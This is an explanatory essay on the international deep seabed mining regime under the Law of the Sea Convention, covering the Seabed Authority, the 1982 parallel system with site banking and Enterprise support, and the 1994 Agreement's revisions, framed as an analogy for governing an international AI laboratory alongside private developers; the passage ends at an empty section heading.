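# The deep seabed mining regime: an international operator beside state-sponsored private contractors, and what it suggests for AI

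## The international seabed, its minerals and the body that governs them

Deep seabed mining means lifting metal-bearing rock from the floor of the deep ocean. Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (the Convention) governs mining on the international seabed, the area outside any country's jurisdiction. It puts the minerals there under the International Seabed Authority (the Authority) in Kingston, Jamaica. It opens them both to the Enterprise, an international mining body that belongs to the Authority, and to states and the companies they sponsor. In 1994, a few months before the Convention came into force, governments rewrote much of Part XI in a second treaty, the 1994 Agreement. No one has yet mined the international seabed commercially, and governments are still negotiating the rules for doing so.

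### Nodules and the Clarion-Clipperton Zone

Most of the interest is in polymetallic nodules. These are dark, lumpy stones, often about the size of a potato, that lie on the mud of flat deep-sea plains, mostly four to six kilometres down. Each grew around a hard core, such as a shark's tooth or a piece of shell, as metals settled out of the water and sediment at a few millimetres every million years. Most of the metal is manganese and iron. Mining companies want the manganese, but they are more interested in the smaller amounts of nickel, copper and cobalt. The annual report of the International Seabed Authority (2026) lists the international study groups for copper and nickel, the International Manganese Institute and the Cobalt Institute among 12 bodies that gained observer status at the Authority in 2025.

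A collector vehicle can gather nodules without drilling or blasting because they lie on top of the mud. Polymetallic sulphides, which build up at hydrothermal vents, and cobalt-rich crusts, which coat the flanks of undersea mountains, are harder to mine. *Sharing benefits of the common heritage of mankind*, by the ocean-policy scholars Jaeckel, Ardron and Gjerde, explains that both deposits have thickness as well as extent, so an applicant has to explore extensively, including by drilling, before it can tell how much a site is worth.

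The Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific is the richest known nodule province. *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a statement against mining there by the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity, puts the zone between Hawaii and Mexico. The International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) lists 19 nodule contracts, 17 of them in this zone. The other two are in the central Indian Ocean and the western Pacific.

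There is disagreement over whether the nodules should be mined at all. According to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026), a news report on the Authority's July meeting, 45 countries have called for a moratorium or a precautionary pause. Opponents expect severe and probably irreversible damage to marine life. Industry advocates say seabed mining would do far less harm than mining on land and would supply metals for renewable energy and defence.

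### The Area and the common heritage of mankind

The Convention calls the international seabed "the Area" and defines it as the seabed, ocean floor and subsoil beyond the limits of national jurisdiction. Coastal states set those limits, so the Area's exact border will not be settled until they have all done so, which will take some time. By 31 March 2026, only 20 members had deposited the necessary charts or coordinates, according to the International Seabed Authority's annual report.

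The Convention has a separate principle for the minerals of the Area, which is that they are the common heritage of mankind. Jaeckel (2024), in *The Area and the Role of the International Seabed Authority*, traces it to a speech at the United Nations in November 1967 by Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador, who proposed that the international seabed be given this status and that an agency with adequate powers administer it. The General Assembly adopted the principle in a 1970 resolution, and the Convention incorporated it twelve years later. Developing countries supported it because only a handful of industrialised states could afford to develop the technology, and without some rule of sharing those few would take everything. Developing countries that exported the same metals from mines on land also worried that a large supply of seabed metal would hurt them.

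Section 2 of Part XI, the United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area*, sets out the most important rules in three articles. Article 136 reads in full: "The Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind." Under Article 137, no state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, and no state, company or person may appropriate any of it. All rights in the resources belong to mankind as a whole, and the Authority acts on mankind's behalf. A nodule can become someone's property only after it is recovered, and only in line with Part XI and the Authority's rules. Article 140 requires mining to benefit mankind as a whole, with particular consideration for developing states and for peoples without self-government, and requires the Authority to provide for equitable sharing of the financial and other economic benefits.

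The Convention does not directly define common heritage. Jaeckel and colleagues derive its content from the surrounding articles: no claims of ownership, common management through the Authority, peaceful use only, protection of the marine environment, research for everyone's benefit, and the sharing of proceeds. The parties also agreed in Article 311 never to amend the basic principle. Sharing is the least developed of these elements. Without mining there is no revenue to divide, and by 2026 the Authority had only produced a concept note for a Common Heritage Fund that might one day distribute it. Jaeckel and colleagues described the principle as largely untested, and it remains so.

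Common heritage is easiest to understand by comparison with the two arrangements it was meant to replace. One is national ownership, which applies on the continental shelf, the seabed that adjoins a country's coast. Under Articles 76 and 77, in the United Nations' *Continental Shelf*, the shelf extends to at least 200 nautical miles where no neighbour's claim intervenes, and further in some places. Only the coastal state may explore and exploit the shelf's minerals, and even if it leaves them in the ground, nobody else may do so without its express consent. The Convention still requires some sharing of revenue or output. On production beyond 200 nautical miles, the coastal state owes 1 per cent of value or volume in the sixth year, rising to 7 per cent from the twelfth, which the Authority distributes to the parties. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral pays nothing.

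The other arrangement is freedom of the high seas, which still governs the water directly above the Area. In the United Nations text of the Convention, Article 87 opens the high seas to every state for navigation, fishing, cable-laying and research, and Article 89 rules out sovereignty over them. This freedom favours those who have ships to use it. A trawler above a nodule field can fish by right, subject to conservation rules, and keep its catch. A mining ship there needs a contract with the Authority before it can lift nodules for sale, and will owe a payment on them. Common heritage therefore bans sovereignty, as the high seas regime does, but requires consent, as national ownership does. It is contested whether common heritage binds states that never joined the Convention, above all the United States.

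### The Authority and the Seabed Disputes Chamber

Every party to the Convention is automatically a member of the Authority. On 31 March 2026 it had 172 members: 171 states and the European Union. Kyrgyzstan and Cambodia were the latest to join. Section 4 of Part XI of the Convention, *The Authority*, sets out the Authority's organs and their tasks.

| Organ | Who sits in it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
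| Assembly | All members, one vote each | Sets general policy, elects the Council, and gives final approval to the budget and the rules |
| Council | 36 members, elected for four years | Acts as the executive: approves plans of work, adopts rules provisionally and oversees mining activity |
| Legal and Technical Commission | Experts whom the Council elects for five years | Examines applications, drafts rules and advises the Council |
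| Secretariat | A Secretary-General and staff | Runs the administration and reports to the Assembly every year |
| Enterprise | A Director-General and a Governing Board, on paper | Would mine the Area itself, and transport, process and sell the minerals |

The Assembly is formally the supreme organ, but the Council takes most of the decisions. Jaeckel finds it odd that a body acting for all humankind should leave so much to 36 governments. Half the Council's seats go to regions and half to interest groups: large consumers of the metals, the biggest investors in seabed mining, exporters who mine the same metals on land, and developing states with special interests such as large populations or no coastline. Jaeckel also notes that the Authority can make regulations that bind every member without its individual consent and with no opt-out, a power few international organisations have.

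The International Seabed Authority exercises these powers with a small staff and budget. Its secretariat had 57 established posts in March 2026, and its budget for 2025 and 2026 together was about $26.4 million. Members pay most of the budget. Annual charges on contractors (the states and companies that hold contracts with the Authority) bring in around 18 per cent of revenue.

Disputes about the Area go to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a group of 11 judges within the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. Private companies can appear before it in their own name, which international courts seldom allow. According to the Tribunal's *Contentious Proceedings Before the Seabed Disputes Chamber*, a company with a state sponsor may bring a case against the Authority over its contract, over acts that harm its legitimate interests, or over damage from the Authority's wrongful conduct.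 The sponsoring state may take part. A party to a contract can insist on commercial arbitration for a dispute about the contract's meaning, but the arbitrators must refer any question about the meaning of Part XI to the Chamber. Member states must enforce the Chamber's decisions as they would those of their own highest court.

The Chamber cannot, however, substitute its judgement for the Authority's on matters within the Authority's discretion, or strike down the Authority's regulations. The Assembly or the Council may also ask it for an advisory opinion, as the Council did for the 2011 opinion on the responsibilities of sponsoring states.

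### Prospecting, exploration and exploitation

The regime divides mining into three stages, with different rights at each. Prospecting is a general search for deposits, including estimates of their size and value. A prospector notifies the Authority but gets no exclusive rights, so competitors may search the same area. Exploration requires a contract, which gives the contractor the exclusive right to study a defined site for a particular mineral, test collecting and processing equipment there, and gather the environmental and economic data needed to decide whether to mine. Exploitation means bringing the minerals up and producing metal for sale.

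Exploration contracts last 15 years, and exploitation contracts could run for 30. Jaeckel stresses that the Authority uses contracts where a national regulator would often issue a licence, and that this gives it less control. The Authority generally cannot change a contractor's terms on its own. When the Council tightened the environmental rules for nodule exploration in 2013, it did not ask existing contractors to renegotiate, so Jaeckel assumes that they continued under the weaker standards. Outsiders have trouble checking this because the Authority publishes the standard clauses but has kept most of the actual contracts confidential.

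Twenty-one contractors held the 31 exploration contracts in force at the end of March 2026, of which 19 were for nodules, 8 for sulphides and 4 for crusts. Some contractors are governments, such as those of India and the Republic of Korea. Others are companies or public research bodies, such as the French and German institutes for marine and earth science. Chinese contractors hold five contracts, more than those of any other country. In return for exclusive rights to its site, a contractor files a report each year, goes through a review every five years and pays for the training of people from developing countries. It may also have to give up part of its site on a set schedule.

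The six oldest exploration contracts date from 2001 and were due to end in 2016. The Council extended them in 2016, 2021 and March 2026, by five years each time, according to the May addendum to the International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026). When the third extension ends, those contractors will have been exploring for 30 years. Equipment tests have also been delayed. Rough seas damaged a China Minmetals collector vehicle before its test in October 2025, and the company postponed the test for a year. Germany's geological institute has moved a test planned for early 2026 to 2027 or 2028 because its machine was not ready.

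The Authority has never granted a contract for exploitation, the third stage. Its Council ended its July 2026 meeting without agreeing on mining rules and postponed further talks until March 2027, Mongabay reported.

### Why the regime matters for AI

If several states founded an international laboratory to develop advanced AI while private developers continued their own work, they would have to decide who pays for the laboratory, whether private developers must share technology with it, and which government answers for each developer's conduct. The drafters of Part XI had to answer the same questions about mining, because their treaty let an international operator and private firms both mine the seabed. Governments changed several of those answers in 1994, and the revised rules have now been in use for three decades. The comparison is loose in at least one respect, because a nodule field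 is a fixed place from which the Authority can exclude everyone but the contractor, and AI development has no such site to allot.

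## The parallel system of 1982: an international miner and sponsored companies

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which wrote the Convention between 1973 and 1982, began with two incompatible plans for mining the Area. *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002) traces both to proposals that governments made in 1970 and 1971. Some industrialised states wanted national companies, private or state-owned, to do all the mining. The Authority would issue licences and have few powers of its own, there would be no production limits, and the industrialised states would have an effective veto. The Group of 77, the bloc of developing states, wanted the Authority to do all the mining through the Enterprise. The Authority could form joint ventures on terms it set, and every state would have one vote.

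Each plan offered one side very little. Under licensing, countries without the technology would have shared ownership of the common heritage but had no way to mine it. The Group of 77's plan would have required the companies that had developed the technology to get permission from a body in which developing states could always outvote the companies' governments.

### The compromise of 1975 and 1976

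A possible compromise appeared in Geneva in the spring of 1975. Stevenson and Oxman (1975), in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*, describe the session from inside the American delegation, which Stevenson led. In a working group, the Americans suggested what they called a banking system. An applicant would submit two mine sites of equal size, and the Authority would keep one. It could then bargain with any state or company over that site for the best financial terms and promises of technology. The Soviet Union proposed a parallel system, in which the Authority would mine one part of the seabed, by itself or through contractors, and states would have exclusive access to another part.

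Christopher Pinto of Sri Lanka, who chaired the working group, used both ideas in his own draft, which the Group of 77 rejected. The session's negotiating text gave the mining to the Authority, which could make arrangements with states and companies "if it considers it appropriate". Apart from a promise of joint ventures on the first ten viable sites, companies had no assured access.

Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, backed the banking idea a year later, in a speech in New York on 8 April 1976 (text in the Ford Library). He said the United States could not accept a treaty that gave the Authority exclusive access to the minerals, or one that restricted companies so tightly that it shut them out. It could accept an Enterprise that mined under the same conditions as everyone else, and a system in which each contractor proposed two sites and the Authority took one, either to mine itself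 or to pass to developing countries. He also offered a share of mining revenue for the poorest countries and a temporary limit on production. He coupled the offer with a threat that American companies, which were years ahead in the technology, could mine alone if there was no treaty.

The conference's next negotiating text included a modified version of this scheme. According to Nandan and colleagues, Japan and the western Europeans were unenthusiastic, and many developing states thought it conceded too much to the industrialised countries. They also objected that a reserved site was no use to an Enterprise that had neither the money nor the equipment to mine it.

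Kissinger asked his staff what meeting that objection would require. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum for the Record* of a meeting shortly before his next trip to the conference, he asked what "making the Enterprise viable" really meant. An official named Katz answered that they would have to agree on a financial plan and on a way to provide the technology. Under Secretary Maw wanted a clear settlement on access in return. Kissinger called one proposal absurd because companies could not have started mining until the Enterprise did.

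Kissinger made the offer public on 1 September 1976. According to the Department of State Bulletin, the United States would agree to finance the Enterprise so that it could begin mining at about the same time as states and companies. The United States would also agree to technology transfers that would erode the industrial states' lead, and to a review of the whole system after a period such as 25 years. Kissinger told reporters that developing countries could reasonably want assurance that the Enterprise would not become "a paper institution". The next day he told President Ford that there was still no agreement on the seabed, but that the American scheme would go into the conference's single text, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1976).

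Kissinger turned a working group's idea for a parallel system into an American commitment, and added the money and technology that made it worth considering for the other side. The conference still took years to settle the details. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the seabed committee, said in 1976 that the hardest problem was what role to give states and private firms. Their role could be guaranteed and permanent, depend on the Authority's choice, or end after an agreed period. The Convention guaranteed them a role, but provided for a later conference that could take it away.

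*Seabed Negotiations* (1977), an article published in the *San Diego Law Review* during the talks, argued that American policy had never directly addressed what the Group of 77 wanted most, political control over ocean mining. The finished treaty partly supports this criticism. Companies got access, but the Authority also got powers over their output and technology that a mere licensing body would not have had.

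### Who may mine: Article 153(2)

Article 153, in the United Nations text of the Convention, has the Authority organise and control all mining activity in the Area. Its second paragraph then says who may carry that activity out. Subparagraph (a) names the Enterprise and nobody else. Subparagraph (b) covers those who work "in association with the Authority". They are:

- states that are parties to the Convention;
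- state enterprises, companies and individuals that have the nationality of a party, or that a party or its nationals effectively control, provided that "such States" sponsor them;
- any group of these that meets the Convention's other requirements.

Nationality is a formal test that, for a company, usually depends on where it is registered. Effective control is about who actually runs the company, but the Convention does not define it and leaves the criteria for sponsorship to the Authority's rules.

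The two tests are joined by "or", so a company needs to pass only one of them to be eligible. The sponsorship rule in Article 4 of Annex III, which contains the basic conditions of mining, is stricter. A company needs the sponsorship of its state of nationality and, if another party or that party's nationals control it, of that party too. A company registered in country A and controlled by investors from country B would need sponsorship from both governments, if both countries were parties. A consortium with several nationalities would need sponsorship from all the states involved.

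Under the Convention, a contractor must show that it has the money and technical ability, and must sign a contract. The Enterprise needs no sponsor and no proof of ability, but the Council must still approve its plan of work. The Enterprise may apply for any part of the Area, while other applicants face extra conditions in reserved areas.

In return, contractors got protections from the Authority's discretion. These protections gave legal form to Kissinger's demand for guaranteed access. Under Article 6 of Annex III, the Authority takes applications in the order they arrive and must approve any that meet the requirements, with a few exceptions. It can revise or end a contract only on grounds laid down in the treaty.

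One of the exceptions limits how much seabed a single state can hold. The Authority can refuse an application if the state behind it would end up with more than 120,000 square kilometres, or 30 per cent, of a 400,000-square-kilometre circle around the site. It can also refuse if the state already has 2 per cent of all the seabed that is neither reserved nor closed to mining. Kissinger had argued in April 1976 that such limits were unnecessary because there were more productive sites than anyone could mine for centuries.

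### Site banking

Articles 8 and 9 of Annex III set out the procedure that supplies the Enterprise with sites. A company or state that has surveyed a stretch of seabed at its own expense applies for a contract. Its application must cover an area large and valuable enough for two mining operations, though the area need not be in one piece. The applicant gives coordinates that divide the area into two parts "of equal estimated commercial value" and hands over all the data it has obtained on both. For nodules, the data include mapping, sampling, the abundance of the nodules and their metal content.

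The Authority then has 45 days to decide which part to reserve, or 90 if it asks an independent expert to check that the applicant has submitted all the required data. The applicant gets the other part. The reservation takes effect once the Authority has approved the applicant's plan of work and the two have signed the contract. These rules do not apply to the Enterprise's own applications or to anyone else's application for an area that is already reserved.

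The Enterprise has the first right to decide whether to mine each reserved area. It can take as long as it likes unless a developing state gives notice that it wants the site, in which case the Enterprise must decide within a reasonable time. If the Enterprise declines, the developing state or a company it sponsors can apply, as several companies later did. The Enterprise can also mine a reserved area in a joint venture.

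An example with invented numbers shows why the applicant has a reason to divide the area fairly. Suppose a company has surveyed 150,000 square kilometres. The western 60,000 hold 12 kilograms of nodules per square metre, and the eastern 90,000 hold 8. All the nodules have the same metal content and are equally easy to collect, so value depends only on weight. Each part then holds 720 million tonnes, and a line between them satisfies Article 8, although the eastern part is much larger.

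If the company moved the line east, adding 22,500 square kilometres to the western part, the west would hold 900 million tonnes and the east 540 million. The Authority chooses which part to take, so it would take the west, leaving the company with 180 million tonnes less than under an equal split. In general, if the whole area is worth V and one part is worth x, the company keeps the smaller of x and V − x, which is largest when x is half of V.

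This is the "I cut, you choose" rule that parents use when two children share a cake. It suited the Authority well, since it had no survey ships and no experience of valuing mines. The Authority only had to judge which half was better, and it got an explored site without paying for the exploration.

The rule works less well when the applicant knows something that the Authority does not. Article 8 covers what is lying on the seabed, but not what the company has learned about its own machines. Suppose the company's collector works poorly on slopes, half of the site is full of them, and the Authority does not know how much this matters. The company can then draw the line so that the sloping half looks slightly richer.

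| | Half with slopes | Flat half |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules according to the submitted data | 740 million tonnes | 700 million tonnes |
| Share that the collector can recover | 50% | 90% |
| Nodules that the collector can recover | 370 million tonnes | 630 million tonnes |

The Authority goes by the data and takes the half with the slopes, which leaves the company with 63 per cent of the nodules that this equipment could lift. To gain this advantage, the company needed both inside knowledge and the ability to predict the Authority's choice. If the Authority had chosen at random, the company would have been as likely to get the bad half as the good one, and its expected share would have been 500 million tonnes, exactly half. An Authority that suspected a trick could therefore toss a coin whenever the two halves looked close, though this would protect it only on average and not at any particular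 site.

The Convention's safeguards against this are weak. The applicant must hand over all its data and promise in writing to fulfil its obligations in good faith. The independent expert checks whether the data is complete, but not whether the halves are equal. The "estimated" value is the value at the time of application, so even an honest split can become unequal as metal prices and equipment change.

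### Technology and money for the Enterprise

Reserving sites did not resolve the 1976 complaint that the Enterprise would have no means of mining them. The drafters therefore added several forms of support for the Enterprise, which were among the most disputed parts of the treaty.

Article 5 of Annex III dealt with the industrial states' lead in technology. Every contractor had to promise in its contract to make the technology it used in the Area available to the Enterprise whenever the Authority asked. This included equipment, manuals, designs, training and technical advice. The Enterprise would pay for it on "fair and reasonable commercial terms", and could invoke the promise only if it could not get equally good technology on the open market. An arbitrator could settle disputes about the price. A contractor that broke the promise could be fined or lose its contract.

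On paper, companies would receive a market price, but their difficulty was that they could not refuse to sell to a competitor. The clause also affected suppliers that had no contract with the Authority. A contractor could use someone else's machinery that was not generally on sale only if the owner gave written assurance that the Enterprise could have it too. Developing states that applied to mine the reserved half of a contractor's site could claim the same help if the Enterprise had not already claimed it.

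The obligation would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. If it never did, contractors would have remained bound indefinitely.

The Enterprise also needed money, and a new international body with no assets or income would struggle to borrow enough to build a mine. Article 11 of Annex IV, the Enterprise's statute, obliged the parties to fund one complete project, from exploration at a single site to the sale of the metals. They would provide half the money as interest-free loans, in proportion to their shares of the United Nations' regular budget. The Enterprise would borrow the other half, and the parties would guarantee that debt in the same proportions. If the project cost $1 billion (an invented figure), a state that paid 10 per cent of the UN budget would lend $50 million and guarantee another $50 million. The statute also exempted the Enterprise from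 payments to the Authority until it could support itself, for up to ten years after commercial production began.

The UN scale mostly follows national wealth, so the largest sums would have come from the countries whose own companies wanted to mine. Their governments would have been paying to set up a competitor to those companies, and the competitor would have had a tax holiday. This Enterprise was very different from the one in Kissinger's April speech, which would have mined under the same conditions as everyone else, but it was close to what he offered in September.

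### Fees and profit shares

Contractors would also have to pay. Article 13 of Annex III set a fee of $500,000 for each application and $1 million a year from the start of the contract. Once commercial production began, a contractor could choose to pay only a charge on the market value of the metals, at 5 per cent for the first ten years and 12 per cent after that. Alternatively, it could pay a smaller charge, of 2 per cent and later 4 per cent, plus a share of its profits from mining. That share began at 35 per cent and could reach 70 per cent on the most profitable portion of earnings, once the contractor had recovered its development costs.

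A contractor with metal sales of $500 million a year would owe $25 million a year under the plain charge, rising to $60 million after ten years, whether or not it made a profit. Under the mixed option it would at first owe $10 million a year plus a share of its profits. A company that expected low or uncertain profits would prefer the mixed option, because it would owe much less in a bad year.

These payments were meant to produce income from the common heritage. After the Authority had covered its running costs, Article 173 allowed it to share the money among states, fund the Enterprise, or compensate developing countries that seabed mining had harmed. Because the rates were in the treaty, companies knew what they would owe before they invested, but the rates were very hard to change if they turned out to be wrong.

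### Production ceilings

Article 151 was for countries that mined the same metals on land and feared the competition. In April 1976 Kissinger had offered them a temporary limit on seabed production, tied to the growth of the nickel market, which he put at about 6 per cent a year. *Telegram 85109 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts* suggested that the embassies in Lima and Santiago point out that the package would help land-based producers, since Peru and Chile exported copper.

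The Convention limited seabed production with a formula based on nickel. The Authority would fit a trend line to fifteen years of world nickel consumption. The ceiling for a given year was all the growth in consumption over the five years before the first seabed mine opened, plus 60 per cent of the growth since. Mines on land would keep the remaining 40 per cent. Limiting nickel also limited the copper, cobalt and manganese in the same nodules.

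Suppose trend consumption rose from 600,000 to 700,000 tonnes in the five years before the first mine opened, and then to 800,000 tonnes. The ceiling would be 100,000 tonnes plus 60 per cent of another 100,000, or 160,000 tonnes. The first 38,000 tonnes of any ceiling belonged to the Enterprise for its initial production, which would leave 122,000 tonnes. No single plan of work could produce more than 46,500 tonnes a year, so there would be room for two private mines of the maximum size but not a third.

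A contractor therefore needed a production authorisation as well as a contract before it could start mining. If applications exceeded the ceiling, the Authority would choose among them. Applications for reserved areas had priority whenever fewer reserved than unreserved areas were in production. The ceiling protected miners on land and kept a place in the market for an Enterprise that would probably start late. It would last at most 25 years, starting five years before the first commercial production.

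Not every developing country stood to gain from restricting supply. Stevenson and Oxman pointed out in 1975 that poor countries which bought these metals could suffer if a treaty kept supplies low and prices high. Their own government also had an interest in avoiding such restrictions, but the point holds. Article 151 also provided for compensation or other help to developing exporters that seabed mining seriously harmed, which would have dealt with their losses without restricting supply.

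### The review conference

The last element of the bargain was a later review of the system. Kissinger had acknowledged the view that it was premature to fix permanent rules for an industry that did not yet exist. Many in the Group of 77 had never accepted a permanent place for private companies, and the review gave them a chance to change the system.

Under Article 155, the Assembly would call a review conference fifteen years after the start of the year in which commercial production began. The conference would consider, among other things, whether the system had benefited mankind as a whole, whether it had prevented monopoly, and whether reserved areas had been mined as much as the others. It could change the system of access, but not existing contracts or the principle of common heritage.

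The voting rules were controversial. Governments had to try for consensus, but if they had not agreed after five years, three quarters of the parties could adopt amendments over the next twelve months. One year after three quarters of the parties had ratified an amendment, it would bind every party, including those that had voted against it. The Group of 77 had about 106 members in 1977, close to the 113 needed if the treaty had 150 parties. An industrial state that joined in return for guaranteed access could lose that guarantee without its consent two decades into production.

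The United States, Germany and the United Kingdom all rejected the Convention in 1982. Nandan and colleagues report that the three states mainly cited dissatisfaction with the seabed regime. Only the 1994 Agreement, which dropped or replaced most of these supports, reopened the way for industrialised states to join.

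## What the 1994 Agreement changed

Ronald Reagan became US President in January 1981, when the text of the Convention was almost finished, and in March he announced a review of it. In a statement of 29 January 1982 (Reagan Library, 1982), he accepted most of the draft but not the seabed mining regime, and set six conditions for American support. The treaty had to (1) avoid deterring mining; (2) assure access for present and future companies and keep the Enterprise from monopolising the minerals; (3) give the United States a say that matched its interests and financial contributions; (4) prevent amendments from taking effect for the United States without the Senate's consent; (5) avoid setting bad precedents for other international organisations; and (6) be likely to win the Senate's approval, which ruled out money for national liberation movements and the compulsory transfer of private technology.

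The conference adopted the Convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it, according to *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1982), a report by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Most of industrial Western Europe and the Eastern bloc abstained, but France, Canada and Japan voted in favour.

On 9 July Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. In his statement, also in the Reagan Library (1982), he praised the rules on navigation, and every problem he listed concerned the seabed. He conceded that demand for the metals did not yet justify mining. He pointed out that the countries that had opposed the treaty or abstained paid more than 60 per cent of contributions to the United Nations. Funding for the Enterprise's first mine depended on the same scale of contributions, so if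 the largest contributors stayed out, the remaining parties would have to cover the shortfall or the Enterprise would go without the money.

### National laws and pioneer investors

Industrial states had meanwhile prepared to mine without the Convention. The United States passed a law in 1980 to license its own companies, and West Germany, Britain, France, the Soviet Union, Japan and Italy had similar laws by 1985. Because two governments could easily license the same patch of seabed, eight states (Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States) signed a Provisional Understanding in August 1984. Each promised not to license a site that another had already allotted. This protected a company against rivals from the other seven countries, but not against Soviet or Indian ones.

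Resolution II, which the conference adopted with the Convention, let early investors register a site as "pioneer investors" before the treaty came into force. They registered with the Preparatory Commission, which did the groundwork for the Authority. To qualify, an investor had to have spent at least $30 million on seabed mining, and at least a tenth of that on surveying the site, by the start of 1983, or of 1985 for developing states. A registered pioneer had the exclusive right to explore up to 150,000 square kilometres and priority over later applicants for production. In return, it paid a $250,000 fee, provided a second site for the Authority and gave up half its own site over time.

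By August 1994 the Commission had registered seven pioneers: India, France, Japan, the Soviet Union (later Russia), China, South Korea and Interoceanmetal, a joint organisation of mostly Eastern European states. France and Japan therefore had a place in both systems. The four private consortia that Resolution II also provided for, with members from North America, Western Europe and Japan, never registered. The pioneers took years to meet their obligations. In 1996 the International Seabed Authority still listed their exploration spending, data, training programmes and surrender of territory as unfinished.

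### Why governments reopened Part XI

Commercial seabed mining had seemed close in the 1970s, but metal prices slumped in the early 1980s. Nickel prices boomed late in the decade, then fell by the early 1990s, partly because of exports from the former Soviet Union. By 1990 Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, the UN Secretary-General, no longer expected commercial mining before the twenty-first century, according to an account of the negotiations in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*. He also noted a turn towards market economies and a new willingness among governments to cooperate.

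These changes made concessions easier. A production ceiling has little value if nobody is about to produce anything, and fewer governments now believed in a state-run mining company. Developing countries also had a financial reason to compromise. They had supplied almost all the ratifications, and if the Convention came into force without the industrial states, they would have to pay for its institutions themselves.

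Pérez de Cuéllar opened informal consultations in July 1990, and his successor, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, continued them. Over four years and 15 meetings, governments worked through nine disputed subjects. They dropped one, the environment, because they no longer thought it controversial, although it is now among the most contested parts of the mining rules. By early 1992 they had fairly detailed solutions for costs, the Enterprise, decision-making, the review conference and technology. For production limits, compensation and financial terms, they decided to agree only on principles and leave the details until mining was imminent. The Authority is still negotiating some of those details.

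On 16 November 1993 the Convention received its sixtieth ratification, so it would come into force a year later with the original Part XI. Negotiators then worked mainly from the "boat paper", a draft by delegates from several developed and developing states. They settled Council voting and the Enterprise last. The General Assembly adopted the Agreement on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions, including Russia's. According to the record of the UN General Assembly's *101st Meeting* (1994), the Russian delegate complained that the text did not guarantee low costs, or equal treatment of pioneers and later investors over a $1 million annual fee.

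### The changes, section by section

The substance of the 1994 Agreement is in an annex of nine sections. The table compares the annex, as printed in the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), with the original terms.

| Subject | Convention, 1982 | Agreement, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and costs (section 1) | A full set of organs, including an Economic Planning Commission | Organs develop as the work requires; the Legal and Technical Commission stands in for the planning body |
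| Enterprise (section 2) | Parties lend or guarantee the cost of one complete project; the Enterprise can mine alone and needs no contract | No party has to pay; the Enterprise must start with joint ventures, sign a contract and meet contractors' obligations |
| Council voting (section 3) | Two-thirds or three-quarters for most matters of substance, consensus for the most sensitive | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds, provided that no chamber objects; the most sensitive matters still need consensus |
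| Review (section 4) | A conference 15 years after commercial production begins, with power to change the system by a three-quarters vote | No compulsory conference; the Assembly may hold a review at any time if the Council recommends it |
| Technology (section 5) | Contractors must supply the Enterprise on request, at a commercial price | Buyers use the open market or joint ventures; if that fails, contractors and sponsoring states must help |
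| Production (section 6) | A ceiling tied to nickel consumption, with a share for the Enterprise | No ceiling; international trade rules apply, including their limits on subsidies |
| Land-based exporters (section 7) | Compensation or other help | An assistance fund, which only contractors' payments and voluntary gifts may finance |
| Financial terms (section 8) | Rates fixed in the treaty; $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year from the start of the contract | Rates left to later rules, within the range for mining on land; $250,000 to apply for one phase; an annual fee only from commercial production |
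| Finance Committee (section 9) | The Council sets up a finance body | Fifteen members, including the five largest contributors for now, who decide matters of substance by consensus |

Besides removing the Enterprise's funding, the Agreement postponed its independence. Until it becomes independent, the Authority's secretariat performs its functions, which are to study markets, data, technology and possible joint ventures. The Council has to consider independence only when it approves someone else's mining plan or receives an application for a joint venture with the Enterprise. Kissinger had offered in 1976 to help the Enterprise start at about the same time as private companies, but the Agreement lets a private company start first.

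Section 2 also weakened the banking of sites. A contractor that gave up half its site now has the right of first refusal on any joint venture in that half. If the Enterprise does not apply to work that half within 15 years, the contractor may apply for it, as long as it offers the Enterprise a partnership. The 15 years start when the half is reserved or when the Enterprise becomes independent, whichever is later, so they have not yet begun.

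Voting by chambers gave the industrial states most of their protection. The consumer, investor and exporter states on the Council each form a chamber of four members, and the developing states among the remaining members form a fourth chamber. A decision with a two-thirds majority still fails if most members of any chamber vote against it. When everyone votes, three investor states can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support.

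Applicants for a contract have still stronger protection. If the Legal and Technical Commission recommends a plan of work, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. If 34 of the 36 members vote to reject a plan and two investors vote to keep it, the plan is approved because the investors' chamber is split two against two. If the Council does nothing, approval is automatic, normally after 60 days. On paper, the 1982 rule favoured applicants even more, since only a consensus of the Council, excluding the applicant's own sponsor, could defeat a recommended plan. But applicants also needed a production authorisation, a requirement the Agreement abolished.

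The 1994 Agreement partly answered Reagan's complaint about amendments by ending the review conference. An amendment to the mining regime still binds all parties once three quarters of them have ratified it. But the Council must approve the amendment by consensus before ratification, which gives each Council member, but no other state, the power to block it.

The Agreement removed the contractors' duty to supply technology to the Enterprise. Contractors must instead cooperate, on commercial terms and with protection for intellectual property, if the Enterprise or a developing state cannot get equipment otherwise. The Agreement also bans preferential treatment of seabed minerals over minerals from other sources, or the reverse, and a contractor that accepts a forbidden subsidy violates the fundamental terms of its contract. This gave countries with mines on land some protection in place of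 the production ceiling, because seabed miners could undercut them but not with unlimited government money.

The new financial terms made it much cheaper for contractors to delay mining. Under the 1982 terms, a contractor that explored for 15 years would have paid $15 million in annual fees before it sold any metal. The Agreement requires no annual fee before commercial production, although the Authority later introduced a much smaller charge for its administrative costs. Under Section 1, the Authority must also extend exploration contracts, by up to five years at a time, if a contractor has tried in good faith but could not finish its preparations, or if economic conditions do not justify mining.

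### How the Agreement overrode the Convention

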